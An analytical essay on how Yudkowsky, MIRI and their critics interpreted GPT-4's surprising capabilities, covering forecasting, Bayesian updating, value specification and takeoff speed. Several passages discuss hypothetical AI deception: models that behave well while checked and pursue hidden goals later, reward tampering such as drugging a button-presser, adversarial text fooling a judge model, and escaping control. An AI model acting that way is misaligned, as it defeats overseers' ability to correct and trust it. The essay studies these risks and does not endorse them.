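OpenAI published GPT-4's scores on a long list of exams, but none of the admissions mentions any of those scores. Yudkowsky could have said, for instance, that he had expected a program of this type to manage translation but fail the bar exam. Nobody said what probability they had assigned beforehand to anything GPT-3 or GPT-4 did, or mentioned a bet on it.

Yudkowsky was capable of being this specific. Longterm Wiki lists a formal bet from 2021, from his dispute with Christiano, in which he gave more than a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school pupils. The wiki marks the prediction as correct, which is a little generous, because somebody who says 16% may still think the event probably won't happen. The number earns credit only by comparison with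 lower ones. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1:

forecast of 16%: (1 − 0.16)² ≈ 0.71

forecast of 5%: (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.90

Lower scores are better, so a forecaster at 16% did somewhat better than a hypothetical one at 5%, and both did badly compared with anyone who had said 60%. Nobody can make even this modest comparison for the language-model surprises. The bet was about mathematics, so it doesn't show how well he had expected GPT-4 to write.

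### A network 1,700 times larger than GPT-3

Yudkowsky did give numbers in one of his statements before GPT-4. In 2021 he told Ngo that GPT-3 had not convinced him that one could straightforwardly extend the GPT architecture to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, train it on 10¹³ samples, and get human-equivalent performance.

He hadn't chosen these figures himself. They came from a recent Open Philanthropy publication that estimated the cost of general AI partly by comparison with the human brain. In his summary, the estimate allowed 10¹⁶ operations for each of 10¹³ training steps, which makes 10²⁹ operations altogether. According to OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters, and its training used 3 × 10¹¹ tokens and about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. If a sample is roughly a token, the comparison is:

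parameters: 3 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 1.75 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1,700

training text: 10¹³ ÷ 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 33

computing power: 10²⁹ ÷ 3.14 × 10²³ ≈ 320,000

Yudkowsky later guessed that GPT-4's training used about 20 times as much computing power as GPT-3's. If so, the training run he had doubted in 2021 was about 16,000 times larger than GPT-4's. Even if GPT-4's had used 1,000 times as much as GPT-3's, the run he doubted would have been about 320 times larger.

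His statement therefore ruled out very little about GPT-4. It would have looked bad if scaling alone had made GPT-4 match people at everything, because there would then have been little reason to doubt that a vastly larger network could too. Otherwise it was compatible with almost any GPT-4, including one that scored in the top tenth on a bar exam and one that barely improved on GPT-3. He also said only that the evidence hadn't convinced him, which is weaker than saying that the huge network would fail. The expectation that GPT-4 exceeded in 2023 must have been a different one.

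### Updating in a predictable direction

Yudkowsky mentioned to Patel the rule that a person's present belief must equal the weighted average of the beliefs they expect to hold later. The rule doesn't determine how far any one result should move a belief, which depends on how much more likely the result is if the belief is true than if it is false.

In this invented example, a forecaster gives a 10% chance that adding layers is enough for general intelligence. The forecaster thinks the next model has an 80% chance of doing something impressive if adding layers is enough and a 20% chance if it isn't, a ratio of four to one.

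after an impressive result: (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 31%

after a dull result: (0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.02 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 3%

The forecaster should give an impressive result a 26% chance and a dull one a 74% chance. Averaging the two later beliefs, weighted by those chances, gives 10% again. The forecaster's belief will probably fall a little, with a smaller chance that it rises a lot.

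Several moves in the same direction don't prove that anyone broke the rule. If the next model is also impressive, with the same odds, the belief rises from 31% to 64%, and a third impressive model takes it to 88%. At the start, the forecaster should have given such a run of three about a 6% chance. But the longer the run, the more reason to suspect that the original 10% was too low.

Yudkowsky had used the same idea on other people in 2021. He argued to Ngo that if people learned almost any specific fact about how the first general AI uses computing power, they would lose faith in estimates based on the human brain, so they should lose some of that faith immediately. Ngo answered that learning the details had had the opposite effect on him. He had found Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution fairly compelling until he looked more closely at how humans came to differ from chimpanzees. Soares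 asked Yudkowsky to withdraw or clarify the claim, and Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to make the argument for exactly what Ngo cared about. Under the rule, people should change their minds early only if they already know which way the evidence will push them, and Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about which way that was.

Applying the rule to Yudkowsky's change of mind requires his probabilities from before and after GPT-4. He said he was no longer willing to say that GPT-6 would not end the world. If the evidence were as strong as in the invented example, that statement could describe someone who went from 10% to 31% or from 1% to 4%.

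## The view that the surprise makes the danger greater

After misjudging GPT-4, Yudkowsky worried more about AI. So did the colleagues for whom Bourgon reported "a further pessimistic update". Their reaction is consistent, though a person who learns of Yudkowsky's mistake might reasonably trust him less and worry less. Someone who expected slow progress and saw fast progress may sensibly become more afraid. Progress they already expected would give them no new reason for fear, so the more confidently Yudkowsky's old theory predicted a model like GPT-4, the less his fears should have grown when it arrived.

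### A mistake about methods

After Yudkowsky told Patel that AI had stayed near human level for longer than he had pictured, Patel asked how his model of intelligence had changed. "Very little," Yudkowsky said. This makes sense if he held two separate beliefs. The first was that an intelligent system works out how the world behaves and finds actions that serve its goals, whatever those goals are. The second was about which kinds of program could do this. If GPT-4 contradicted only the second, a machine smarter than people and with alien goals is as dangerous as he always said. It is also closer, because a cruder method than he expected can produce it.

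Early aviation offers a parallel. In 1900 someone could have understood how a wing produces lift and still have bet that the first successful aeroplane would flap its wings. They would have lost the bet in 1903, when the Wright Flyer flew with fixed wings and propellers, but that would not have shown that their account of lift was wrong. Engineers could test such an account separately. When the Wrights' 1901 glider produced much less lift than published figures had led them to expect, they built a wind tunnel and took their own measurements. Nobody can run a comparable test on minds far above human level, so it is harder to tell whether a failed forecast came from a bad bet or a bad theory.

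In Yudkowsky's case the two beliefs weren't fully separate. In arguing with Hanson about how intelligence is structured, he had claimed that humanlike skill in one field needs most of a mind behind it. GPT-4 is evidence against that claim, because it wrote fluently and did well on a bar exam while lacking many other abilities. "Very little" therefore understates what he had to revise. But the core of his warning doesn't depend on the claim, because a capable system with the wrong goals could do great harm even if its skills had arrived one at a time.

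### Simpler programs, less insight

Yudkowsky's second reason for alarm was that the method that worked is bad for alignment. He told Patel that success through stacking layers "makes everything a lot more grim", because the programs' contents become more opaque as the programs get simpler.

The code for a transformer is fairly short. Nearly everything that makes the model capable is in its parameters, and enlarging the model adds many more parameters but hardly any code. Nobody chose the parameters individually or can read them as a programmer reads rules. In the discussion that Hughes hosted, Yudkowsky said that AIs are "grown more than built". If companies can make models more capable by enlarging them, they don't have to understand how the new abilities work before selling them.

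He compared language models with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. He thought people understood AlphaZero's goals much better. Nobody can fully read its neural network either, but that network only rates positions and suggests moves. A search procedure written by people uses those ratings to look for the moves most likely to win. A language model has no comparable search procedure. Training rewards it for predicting text by every kind of author, so it learns to continue text as any of them would, and nothing in its code specifies what goals it pursues while doing so, if it has any.

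Patel hoped that training on human text would at least give the model something like a human psychology. Yudkowsky answered that an actress who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer doesn't become Buffy. He said that a program that can predict everyone on the internet is unlike any one of them. To predict what a person making a plan will say, it must be able to work out the plan, so the ability to plan must be somewhere in its parameters. He thought GPT-4 wasn't smart enough for elaborate deception, but he suspected that once models could imitate cleverer people, whatever was doing the imitating would develop coherent aims of its own. He admitted this was "not airtight logic".

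Patel also asked whether AI trained on human text was at least more likely to turn out well than AI produced by a ruthless simulation of evolution. Yudkowsky conceded that it was, perhaps ten times more likely, and then described the improvement as "0% instead of 0%". How much a tenfold increase matters depends on the starting chance. It would raise 5% to 50%, but it would raise one in ten thousand only to one in a thousand, which is still hopeless. Yudkowsky can dismiss the good news about human text on the grounds that the chance of survival was close to zero all along, but then losing insight into the programs can't have reduced that chance by much either.

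Yudkowsky cited the models' behaviour as evidence that the problem was already getting worse. Patel suggested that a method that made GPT-3 behave, such as further training on human feedback, should mostly work on its successors. Yudkowsky replied that it hadn't really worked on GPT-3, and that the larger models had then failed in new ways that caught their makers "utterly flat-footed". Patel compared this to the Apollo programme, where engineers learned from early failures. Yudkowsky agreed that people were learning, but moved one hand slowly to show their pace and the other rapidly to show how fast the models were gaining abilities.

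Patel's best reply was that nobody knew what was going on inside these systems, and "that also goes through you." If Yudkowsky couldn't see inside them either, perhaps the training worked. Yudkowsky said he expected the training to break down predictably as the systems became smarter. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts much of the argument from opacity. He writes that many of the risks of generative AI come from opacity and would be much easier to deal with if people could interpret the models. But he adds that opacity also makes it hard to find definitive evidence that these dangers exist on a large scale. People who can't see inside a system have less reason to call it safe, but also less reason to be certain it will harm them. Yudkowsky needs his other argument, that most possible futures have no humans in them, to conclude that disaster is nearly certain.

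### Help from near-human AI

Part of the surprise looked like good news, because people would have more time if AI stayed near human level for a while. Patel proposed using that time to have the AIs themselves work on alignment, which Yudkowsky called "the nightmare application". An AI that helps enhance human intelligence needs to understand biology, which he already thought unsafe. One that works on alignment needs to understand AI design, human psychology, computer security and the ways AI can go wrong, and it would need nearly the same knowledge to escape control.

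He also doubted that anyone could check its work. If an AI predicts how a protein folds, a laboratory can test the prediction with crystallography. If it proposes a way to align a superintelligence, the early tests all take place while the system is too weak to kill anyone, and the method may pass them and then fail on a stronger system. He pointed out that effective altruists had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano and still couldn't tell who was right, even though both, by his account, were honest and human.

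Patel thought the choice would be easy if each man wrote his method down as something close to code. Yudkowsky disagreed, because the code wouldn't show what happens when the system becomes dangerously smart. This problem is serious for proposals that hand over the whole task at once, but less serious for smaller jobs whose results people can inspect. Yudkowsky himself said that research into what goes on inside models produces such results.

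### Distrust of his own reassurance

Yudkowsky's third reason was that he was no longer confident he could say which model would be harmless. He still thought GPT-5 would probably not end the world, but he had also thought this kind of AI would not get as far as GPT-4.

A forecaster who has just made a large mistake should widen the range of outcomes in both directions, since the next model might as easily fall short of expectations as exceed them. For someone deciding whether to build it, though, a disappointing model wastes money, while a sufficiently powerful one might kill everybody. So lower confidence in the forecast can justify more caution even if the average prediction stays the same.

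He gave Patel a further reason to stop early, which was that a legal limit on computing power wouldn't stop progress completely. Researchers would keep finding algorithms that get more out of each operation. Suppose the limit is C, the efficiency of algorithms doubles every d years, and a model becomes dangerous when it has the equivalent of D operations at today's efficiency. After t years under the limit:

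equivalent computing power = C × 2^(t/d)

time until danger = d × log₂(D ÷ C)

If efficiency doubles every year and the danger begins at 1,000 times the limit, there are about 10 years to spare. If governments wait and set the limit ten times higher, there are about 6.6 years. Yudkowsky gave no such figures, but he made the same point when he said that a halt starting from GPT-5 would leave "a bunch less lifeline". Nobody knows what D is, but someone who has just underestimated these systems has some reason to think it is lower than they had supposed.

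The weakness of this argument is that it gives no criterion for when caution could end. It would have supported a halt before GPT-3 almost as well as one after GPT-4, and a harmless future model wouldn't refute it. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and humanity has survived, but Yudkowsky had told Patel that this was the likelier outcome, so it tells us little about whether he was right to be cautious.

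### What sympathetic readers concluded

Some readers who shared much of MIRI's outlook drew a milder conclusion. In October 2023, a LessWrong commenter in the argument over *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* wrote that the surprising lesson of GPT-4 was that it is possible to build a system that is clearly below human level overall and yet writes fluently, recalls facts, reasons a little and is creative. Many people had thought that only human-level minds could do these things. The commenter thought such systems occupied "a natural and wide band" below human ability.

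The commenter drew from this "a small update" towards some parts of alignment being easier, and "a massive update towards capabilities being way easier". The alignment update was small because MIRI had consistently placed the hard problems at human level and above, so a weaker system that behaves well doesn't test them. The capabilities update was massive because a simple network had developed at least the beginnings of general intelligence by training to predict text, which seems like an arbitrary task. According to the commenter, even Yudkowsky had thought that people would need some detailed understanding of how thinking works to get started, perhaps through complicated designs or the hand-written methods of older AI. Someone replied rejecting the part about older AI but praising the rest. The commenter then explained that the list of methods was meant loosely, and recalled that in 2008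 Yudkowsky had been fairly agnostic about which ones might work.

This reading is more balanced than Yudkowsky's because it counts the same observation as a small reason for hope. The commenter also allowed that MIRI's people might be making the opposite mistake to everyone else's, by learning too little from systems below human level. A reader who sets aside all evidence from such systems can't be reassured until the dangerous ones exist. The line between systems below and above human level has also become harder to apply since 2023, because AI systems are now far better than people at some things and still worse at others.

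Max H similarly wrote on LessWrong, in *All of Max H's Comments + Replies*, that the behaviour of current language models "is not much evidence either way". When someone objected that AI was managing longer and longer tasks, and that this should change people's minds, Max H answered that it wasn't yet automating anything that older technology couldn't have automated in principle. Max H also wrote that a good junior developer was still a better choice than the available AI products for almost any real programming project. These were sensible reasons for waiting, but they no longer hold, because AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anyone who set the early models aside for these reasons needs to reconsider the question.

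### Patel's witch trial

When Yudkowsky said that simpler programs made everything more grim, Patel asked what kind of world would have made him more optimistic. Patel compared the reasoning to a witch trial in which the accused is put into boiling water. If she burns, she is a witch, and if she doesn't, she must have used her powers. Patel worried that nothing would have made Yudkowsky less afraid, since slow progress would not have refuted his theory and fast progress had made him more afraid.

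Yudkowsky said he would have been far more hopeful if AI in 2023 had looked like much more powerful versions of the programs of 2001, when he was entering the field. An AI system then would produce an output "and you had any idea why," he said, and aligning AI had looked far less hopeless to him.

That answer does name an observation that could have counted the other way. Researchers might have reached GPT-4's level with programs that people could read, and anyone could have checked whether they had. He had also criticised the opacity of neural networks on safety grounds in his 2008 book chapter, so he had said which way their success would count long before they succeeded. The defence would be weak if he had thought of it only afterwards, which makes the chapter stronger evidence against the charge than anything he said to Patel.

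In 2008, however, he had also dismissed the usual kind of symbolic AI as a route to general intelligence. If the hopeful outcome was a more powerful version of symbolic AI, he had considered it nearly impossible, so its failure to happen should barely have lowered his hopes. His answer makes more sense if he meant the carefully designed system, with several specialised parts, that he had once expected people to build. He had thought such a system a real possibility, and people might have understood it better than a transformer, so losing that prospect could reasonably have made him less hopeful.

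He was more specific about what might encourage him in future. He posted the question *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern …* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, with himself as the judge. The pattern has to be inside a language model and have a meaning that AI and cognitive science didn't know in 2006.

His example of what wouldn't qualify was a paper about GPT-J-6B, a language model with six billion parameters. The researchers reported finding where the model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France. By altering the model there, they could make it act as though the tower were in Rome, even when somebody asked for directions from Berlin. Yudkowsky accepted that this located a fact, but AI programmers had been able to write down "the tower is in Rome" for decades, and the paper didn't explain how the model worked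 out directions. He also ruled out finding maps made of spatial coordinates, or standard statistical methods such as linear regression, inside a model. He wanted some insight into what lets these programs do things that no program could do in 2006, such as invent a new joke or hold a realistic conversation.

At one point traders put the chance of success at 26%. Unlike Yudkowsky's answer about 2001, the question has a deadline and a possible result that would go against his expectations. But the result depends on his own judgement of what counts as new, and he didn't say how much a yes would raise his estimate of humanity's chances. He set a much stricter condition when he spoke with Patel. He suggested offering $100 billion in prizes for working out what happens inside GPT-4, and said that once physicists had claimed them, people could "revisit whether or not we can do this and not die".

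## The view that GPT-4's grasp of human values should have changed MIRI's mind

Yudkowsky wanted people to understand what goes on inside a language model before he would feel more hopeful. Matthew Barnett thought GPT-4's answers to questions about right and wrong were already something useful that people could inspect. In October 2023 Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now think alignment is somewhat easier than they used to think.

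He accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people value. But he thought MIRI's leaders had also said it was hard to specify those values in a form a machine could use, and that GPT-4 had come close to doing so.

### The outcome pump

Much of the argument goes back to a story from 2007. Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagined a device called the outcome pump, which contains a tiny time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the device keeps resetting time until that outcome happens. It can also favour one outcome over another by resetting it less often:

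new odds of A against B = old odds × (1 − reset chance of A) ÷ (1 − reset chance of B)

If the device has a 99% chance of resetting time when a fair coin lands heads and a 1% chance when it lands tails, the odds of tails go from even to 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99 to 1.

In the story, a fire has trapped the user's mother in a building, and the user is in a wheelchair. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies the request because it moves her away from the centre. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

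Yudkowsky thought no list of patches to the wish would ever be long enough. The user wants their mother alive, unhurt and not traumatised, would prefer the family dog to survive too, and has never written any of this down. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the story. He complained that people were using it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He said the example, which isn't about an AI, shows how complicated human values are, and therefore how much someone would have to get a superintelligence to want.

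Others at the institute had used the story more loosely. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 piece by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, presents the pump as a more accurate picture of advanced AI than a "super-butler". Muehlhauser wrote that a mind that didn't evolve with ours "wouldn't know what not to do". Taken literally, that phrase is about what an AI would know, which is the reading Yudkowsky rejects. But Muehlhauser was writing for beginners, and one loose phrase is weak evidence of what the institute's researchers believed.

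### The exchange with Christiano in 2022

GPT-3 already had some of the common sense that the pump lacks. *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer* suggests that an AI could check whether a simulated human would approve of each action it is considering. For instance, the AI could check whether Jean-Luc Picard, the captain in *Star Trek*, would approve of turning everything into paperclips.

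Soares responded to this kind of optimism in his 2022 post about AIs that improve themselves. He wrote that MIRI, too, expected GPT-3 to give the approved answers to simple ethical word problems, and had never thought that was the hard part. He asked critics to get MIRI's predictions before saying that a result had refuted them.

Christiano replied underneath that he partly agreed with Soares but thought Yudkowsky's writing encouraged the misunderstanding. As an example, he quoted an old comment of Yudkowsky's in which an AI describes the effects of two plans for rescuing a grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. Yudkowsky had asked whether an AI that didn't know music was valuable would mention the loss, and said that if it listed every consequence instead, nobody would ever finish reading. Christiano thought this worry made sense only if any AI weak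 enough to be safe would struggle to tell which consequences people care about, and GPT-3 already seemed to him to understand enough to tell.

Soares agreed that GPT-3 could handle problems like the one about the music. But he said it couldn't do a deeper kind of reasoning about consequences, and that he would gladly say in advance which results would count against him. Christiano answered that MIRI often dismissed other people's plans because they required an AI to do something it wouldn't be able to do until it was too late, so MIRI ought to say which tasks it meant. As far as he could tell, nothing would contradict Soares's theory "until the end of days".

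Christiano also argued that the behaviour of today's systems is evidence against the theory that powerful AI will make plans whose consequences it can't explain. If today's systems made such plans, that would support the theory, so the fact that they mostly don't must count against it. It can count for little only if the theory's supporters were already confident that early systems wouldn't make such plans.

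Soares then named some tasks, including reading a large program and fixing an error that depends on the behaviour of the whole system. He doubted an AI could do this until it was close to doing the core work of programming. He also said he would be surprised if coding assistants improved smoothly until they could build something as complex as Twitter unaided. He conceded that he lost "a few Bayes points each day" (a little credibility) to Christiano, because Christiano had predicted each small step more firmly. AI agents have since become far better at long software tasks, so the remark about coding assistants looks much weaker than it did in 2022.

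In another comment relevant to Barnett's argument, Soares said he read the grandmother story, "perhaps ahistorically", as being about how hard it is to specify precisely what you want.

### Barnett's argument

Suppose an AI chooses actions with a function U, which gives every outcome a score:

chosen action = the action whose expected outcome has the highest U

One task is to supply a function U that scores outcomes roughly as people would, and another is to make the AI maximise it. Barnett called the first task "value identification" or "value specification". He distinguished it from an AI merely understanding human values, because such an AI might lie about them or stay silent, and then nobody could use its understanding as U.

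He quoted several older texts to show that MIRI had thought both jobs were hard. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky explained the difficulty of alignment with a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong function. Soares wrote the same year that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" by the standards of fiction about AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's function left out other things Mickey cares about.

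The best evidence is a later passage in the 2017 talk, where Soares said that the critical work lay mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the AI's choices correctly to the resulting function. These two tasks are almost the same as Barnett's two jobs.

Barnett thought GPT-4 had largely done the first of them. It gives sensible answers to ethical questions and usually does what the user meant, even when the request is badly worded. He expected that people would soon be able to describe an outcome to such a model, or show it a picture, and use its judgement as U, and that this judgement would be about as good as an ordinary person's. He argued that the story of the outcome pump required no more than this, since Yudkowsky had described the missing information as the judgements "you would make". Barnett offered to bet that AI would soon tell good outcomes from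 bad ones about as reliably as people do.

He didn't say that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone knows how to make a powerful AI maximise the function once they have it.

### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He argued that an AI's predictions improve as it gets smarter, but he saw no reason why its preferences should become more like ours. He said the complexity of wishes matters because people have to get something complicated into the AI's preferences. He compared GPT-4's understanding to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful if the machine could work but are no reason to think it will. He acknowledged that MIRI hadn't expected GPT-4 and so hadn't worded its old explanations to prevent this confusion.

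Bensinger treated understanding people and caring about them so differently because, he argued, reality "bites back" against false beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about people will probably reason badly about astrophysics and economics too, and its failures will expose the fault, but an AI that doesn't care about people may still be excellent at both subjects.

A commenter called 1a3orn objected that trainers can penalise whatever bad behaviour they choose, just as they penalise a wrong prediction. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI that people are training to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it really wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes the best way to get what it wants is to make the diamonds its programmers want. It will behave just like an AI that wants diamonds, so training has nothing to correct. 1a3orn wasn't persuaded. Trainers control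 every reward, and 1a3orn saw no reason for an AI to develop such a hidden aim unless something in its training rewarded it.

The two sides disagree about how much an AI's grasp of human values helps in giving it good preferences, and the old texts can't settle this. 1a3orn thinks it helps a lot, because training can turn that grasp into good preferences. Bensinger thinks an AI could understand human values perfectly and still want something else.

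Evan Hubinger, who by then had left MIRI for Anthropic, put a related point in terms of complexity. Assume that training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the data, and measure a goal by the number of bits it takes to point to it, given everything the AI already knows. Then, roughly:

chance of intended goal ÷ chance of rival goal = 2^(bits for rival − bits for intended)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 500 bits to specify the intended goal and 480 to specify a rival. The rival is about a million times more likely, since 2²⁰ is about a million. A smarter AI with a better picture of the world might need only 60 bits for the intended goal and 40 for the rival. Human values would then be far easier to point to, but the rival would still be about a million times more likely. On this argument, GPT-4's understanding is good news only if it makes human values easier to point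 to than the alternatives. Hubinger's main worry was that almost any long-term goal could serve as the rival, because an AI with such a goal would have reason to behave well in training and pursue the goal later.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned the distinction itself, asking how anybody knew that GPT-4 merely predicts what people prefer and doesn't prefer it too. We can't tell how it is organised inside from the fact that its makers trained it to predict text. Max H replied that a language model outputs only a set of probabilities for the next token, and that programmers decide what to do with them. This is true but doesn't answer Turner, who was asking about what produces the output.

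Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, granted that current models do care about people's preferences, but said the problem had always been to make powerful ones care robustly. His position is easier to test than Yudkowsky's, because he said he would change his mind if there were a model that users couldn't trick into misbehaving even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs.

### What MIRI had believed

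Bensinger again admitted that AI had become good at language sooner than he and Yudkowsky expected. But he said this would show that alignment is easy only to someone who used to think it looked hard largely because AI was bad at language. He said that if anyone at MIRI had believed that in the past 20 years, it should be easy to find them saying so. He cited MIRI's 2014 research agenda, saying that MIRI had gone out of its way there to make clear that the problem wasn't AI being bad at language.

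Soares quoted the abstract of his paper on value learning, where he had written that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. He also remembered talking with people from OpenAI, or maybe Anthropic, in late 2021 or early 2022. They had suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions, and he had predicted that the models would find them no harder than other questions. If his memory is right, he made the kind of advance prediction he had asked others to request, but he produced no record of it.

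Barnett responded that all three had misread him and were refuting a claim he had explicitly rejected, that MIRI expected AI not to understand human values. A commenter defended him against Bensinger on similar grounds, arguing that quotations about what a superintelligence would understand don't show what MIRI expected of GPT-4, which is not a superintelligence.

Barnett was partly responsible for the confusion. After publication he added a paragraph to clarify his thesis, although the version his critics answered already drew the distinction. A year later, he stood by the argument but said he had been "too careless" with his language.

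Bensinger then accepted that a function people can consult is different from skill with language, but he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. Barnett replied with a page from Arbital, a website that hosted many of Yudkowsky's explanations of alignment, and said he assumed Yudkowsky had written it. The page describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value", and says that, for a superintelligence, having such a function "probably solves the whole problem".

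That passage is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's statement, but it doesn't fully support Barnett's argument. GPT-4 judges a description in words, as an ordinary person might, which falls far short of the standard on the page. Barnett acknowledged that his argument would be weaker if the function had to be nearly perfect.

### How good the function has to be

Several people thought a powerful AI would need a much better grasp of human values than GPT-4's. Vaniver, a LessWrong commenter, agreed that the model was "pretty good" at extracting preferences, but thought the necessary standard rises with an AI's power. Soares expected a powerful AI that pushed as hard as it could towards GPT-4's idea of morality to produce a bad future, because what people approve of and what is actually good are different concepts that diverge in situations nobody has been in. He also thought that choosing the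 right target was less than a fifth of the problem, and that most of it was getting an AI to aim at any chosen target at all, even making diamonds.

Someone objected that MIRI now seemed to demand superhuman moral judgement, although it had earlier illustrated the problem with a mother in a burning building. Barnett asked why Soares had talked about Mickey Mouse if an ordinary person's judgement would never be enough. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky would prefer to enhance human intelligence before building general AI, and enhanced humans wouldn't have perfect values either.

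Bensinger denied that he wanted a more moral AI. He said he would be satisfied with one that built the equipment for copying human brains into computers and then shut itself down, without thinking about ethics at all. He had also helped write MIRI's main pieces about Mickey and the cauldron. He said they were meant to show that even a small task is strangely difficult to write as a formal goal that is safe to maximise, and it hadn't occurred to him that anybody would ask when a neural network might fill a real bucket. A commenter called dsj remembered it differently, saying that MIRI had told people "over and over again" that nobody knew how to give a general AI a simple, limited task.

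Both memories may be accurate, because a theorist can study the cauldron example as a mathematical problem while the audience hears a prediction about machines. GPT-4 doesn't solve the mathematical problem, but it handles the everyday version reasonably well, so people who believed the prediction had good reason to change their minds.

### What a good judge of outcomes is worth

Bensinger kept asking how anyone could use GPT-4's judgement to solve a major part of alignment. One reader summarised Barnett's view as saying that a very short piece of code can now point to human values, because it only has to call GPT and ask what is good. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. Bensinger replied that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. People have always been able to consult a human judge, and that hasn't solved alignment.

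Some of what is new about language models is lost in this comparison, because a person on the phone is slow, knows little about the decision and can't answer a million questions a day. One commenter argued that a language model could be part of the AI and share all the AI's knowledge of the situation. Another, gallabytes, suggested making AI systems reason in text that people can read, which was also the aim of MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project. Bensinger thought ideas like this might help only a little. Yudkowsky agreed that, for this reason, it would be "a small update in favor" of success if language models ended up at the centre of powerful AI. He thought the opacity of deep learning was a much larger update against it.

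The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pressed Barnett for a concrete plan. As Kokotajlo understood it, developers would ask a future model whether each outcome was good, use its answers as the reward for training a second AI that acts in the world, and rely on some further method to make that AI really adopt the goal. Barnett said this was basically his proposal, though engineers would have to adjust it. He gave it a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction.

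Kokotajlo thought the last step sounded like "basically the whole alignment problem". He imagined the second AI reading a paper that contains a harmful text which would trick the judge into giving it a high score. If the AI has learned to want whatever the judge would score highly, it will produce that text, even after training ends and the rewards stop. In this example, the AI would do so however well the judge answers ordinary moral questions.

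Yudkowsky and Barnett returned to the matter under the outcome pump story, some time after the May 2024 note. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because something physical has to carry the score. If a person presses a button to reward the AI, the AI may find that it can drug the person or build a robot to press the button. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, since judging work is usually easier than producing it and simpler tools can help. He also said he objected only to how people had used the story in larger arguments about AI, not to the story itself.

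Another participant in that discussion doubted that those larger arguments depended much on complexity. If developers have no control over an AI's goals, and it takes N bits to specify the right one, the chance of getting it by luck is about 1 in 2^N. At 20 bits, that is about one in a million, so developers would be very unlikely to get even very simple values. Complexity makes a practical difference only if developers can control some of the bits but not all.

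By 2025 the public argument had moved further towards whether training gives an AI the goals its makers intend. MIRI has long compared training to evolution. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, yet people who understand this still use contraceptives. After Yudkowsky and Soares published a book about the danger that year, the philosopher William MacAskill reviewed it and argued with Bensinger about the review. Harms works at MIRI, but in *Max Harms's Shortform* he agreed with MacAskill that the comparison is informative but of limited value. He wrote that the most basic difference is that evolution wasn't trying to do anything. AI companies do have aims, and they can retrain a model when they see it misbehave. Retraining helps against every wrong goal except one that makes the model behave well for as long as anyone is checking.

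## The view that the surprise counts against a sudden takeoff

Most of the argument about GPT-4's grasp of human values was about alignment, but one comment in the October 2023 thread also addressed the speed of takeoff. The commenter gallabytes told Yudkowsky that "the world turned out much more gradual than you expected", and that people could learn something from which abilities had come first. Yudkowsky's reply discussed alignment but did not address the point about gradualness.

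The critics argue that a gradual takeoff would include years of useful but incomplete systems. If such systems surprised Yudkowsky, they say, he had thought them less likely than Christiano had, and he should move towards Christiano's view on takeoff as well as on scaling.

### What Christiano expected

In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before any takeoff. He thought AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks, whereas Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that it would go quickly from much worse than people to much better. Christiano expected that once AI's output in a field matched people's, its impact would take about a year to double, rather than weeks.

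Coding assistants have developed roughly as Christiano said they would. Yudkowsky had told him that he himself would have no right to be very surprised if OpenAI's coding model, Codex, stagnated for five years, or if it made a huge leap within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. Steady improvement doesn't contradict that, but Christiano deserves more credit because he had committed to predicting it.

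The question that most closely connects scaling and takeoff is whether GPT-3 lacked something essential. A week later, in a discussion with colleagues, Christiano said he didn't feel that GPT-3 was missing a "core of generality". He expected its successors to "gracefully glide up" to human level with more layers and perhaps a different training objective. Yudkowsky also expected GPT-3's apparent lack of real understanding to go away before the end, but only after "a big architectural innovation, not Stack More Layers".

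Yudkowsky also thought that if GPT-style systems stopped improving until somebody found such an innovation, it would support his view that humans differ in kind from the ancestors they share with chimpanzees. By the rule of probability he later cited to Patel, the opposite result must count against that view. GPT-4 went past the point where he had expected adding layers to stop working, so it should have made him less confident that an ingredient is missing and that a takeoff will start when somebody finds it.

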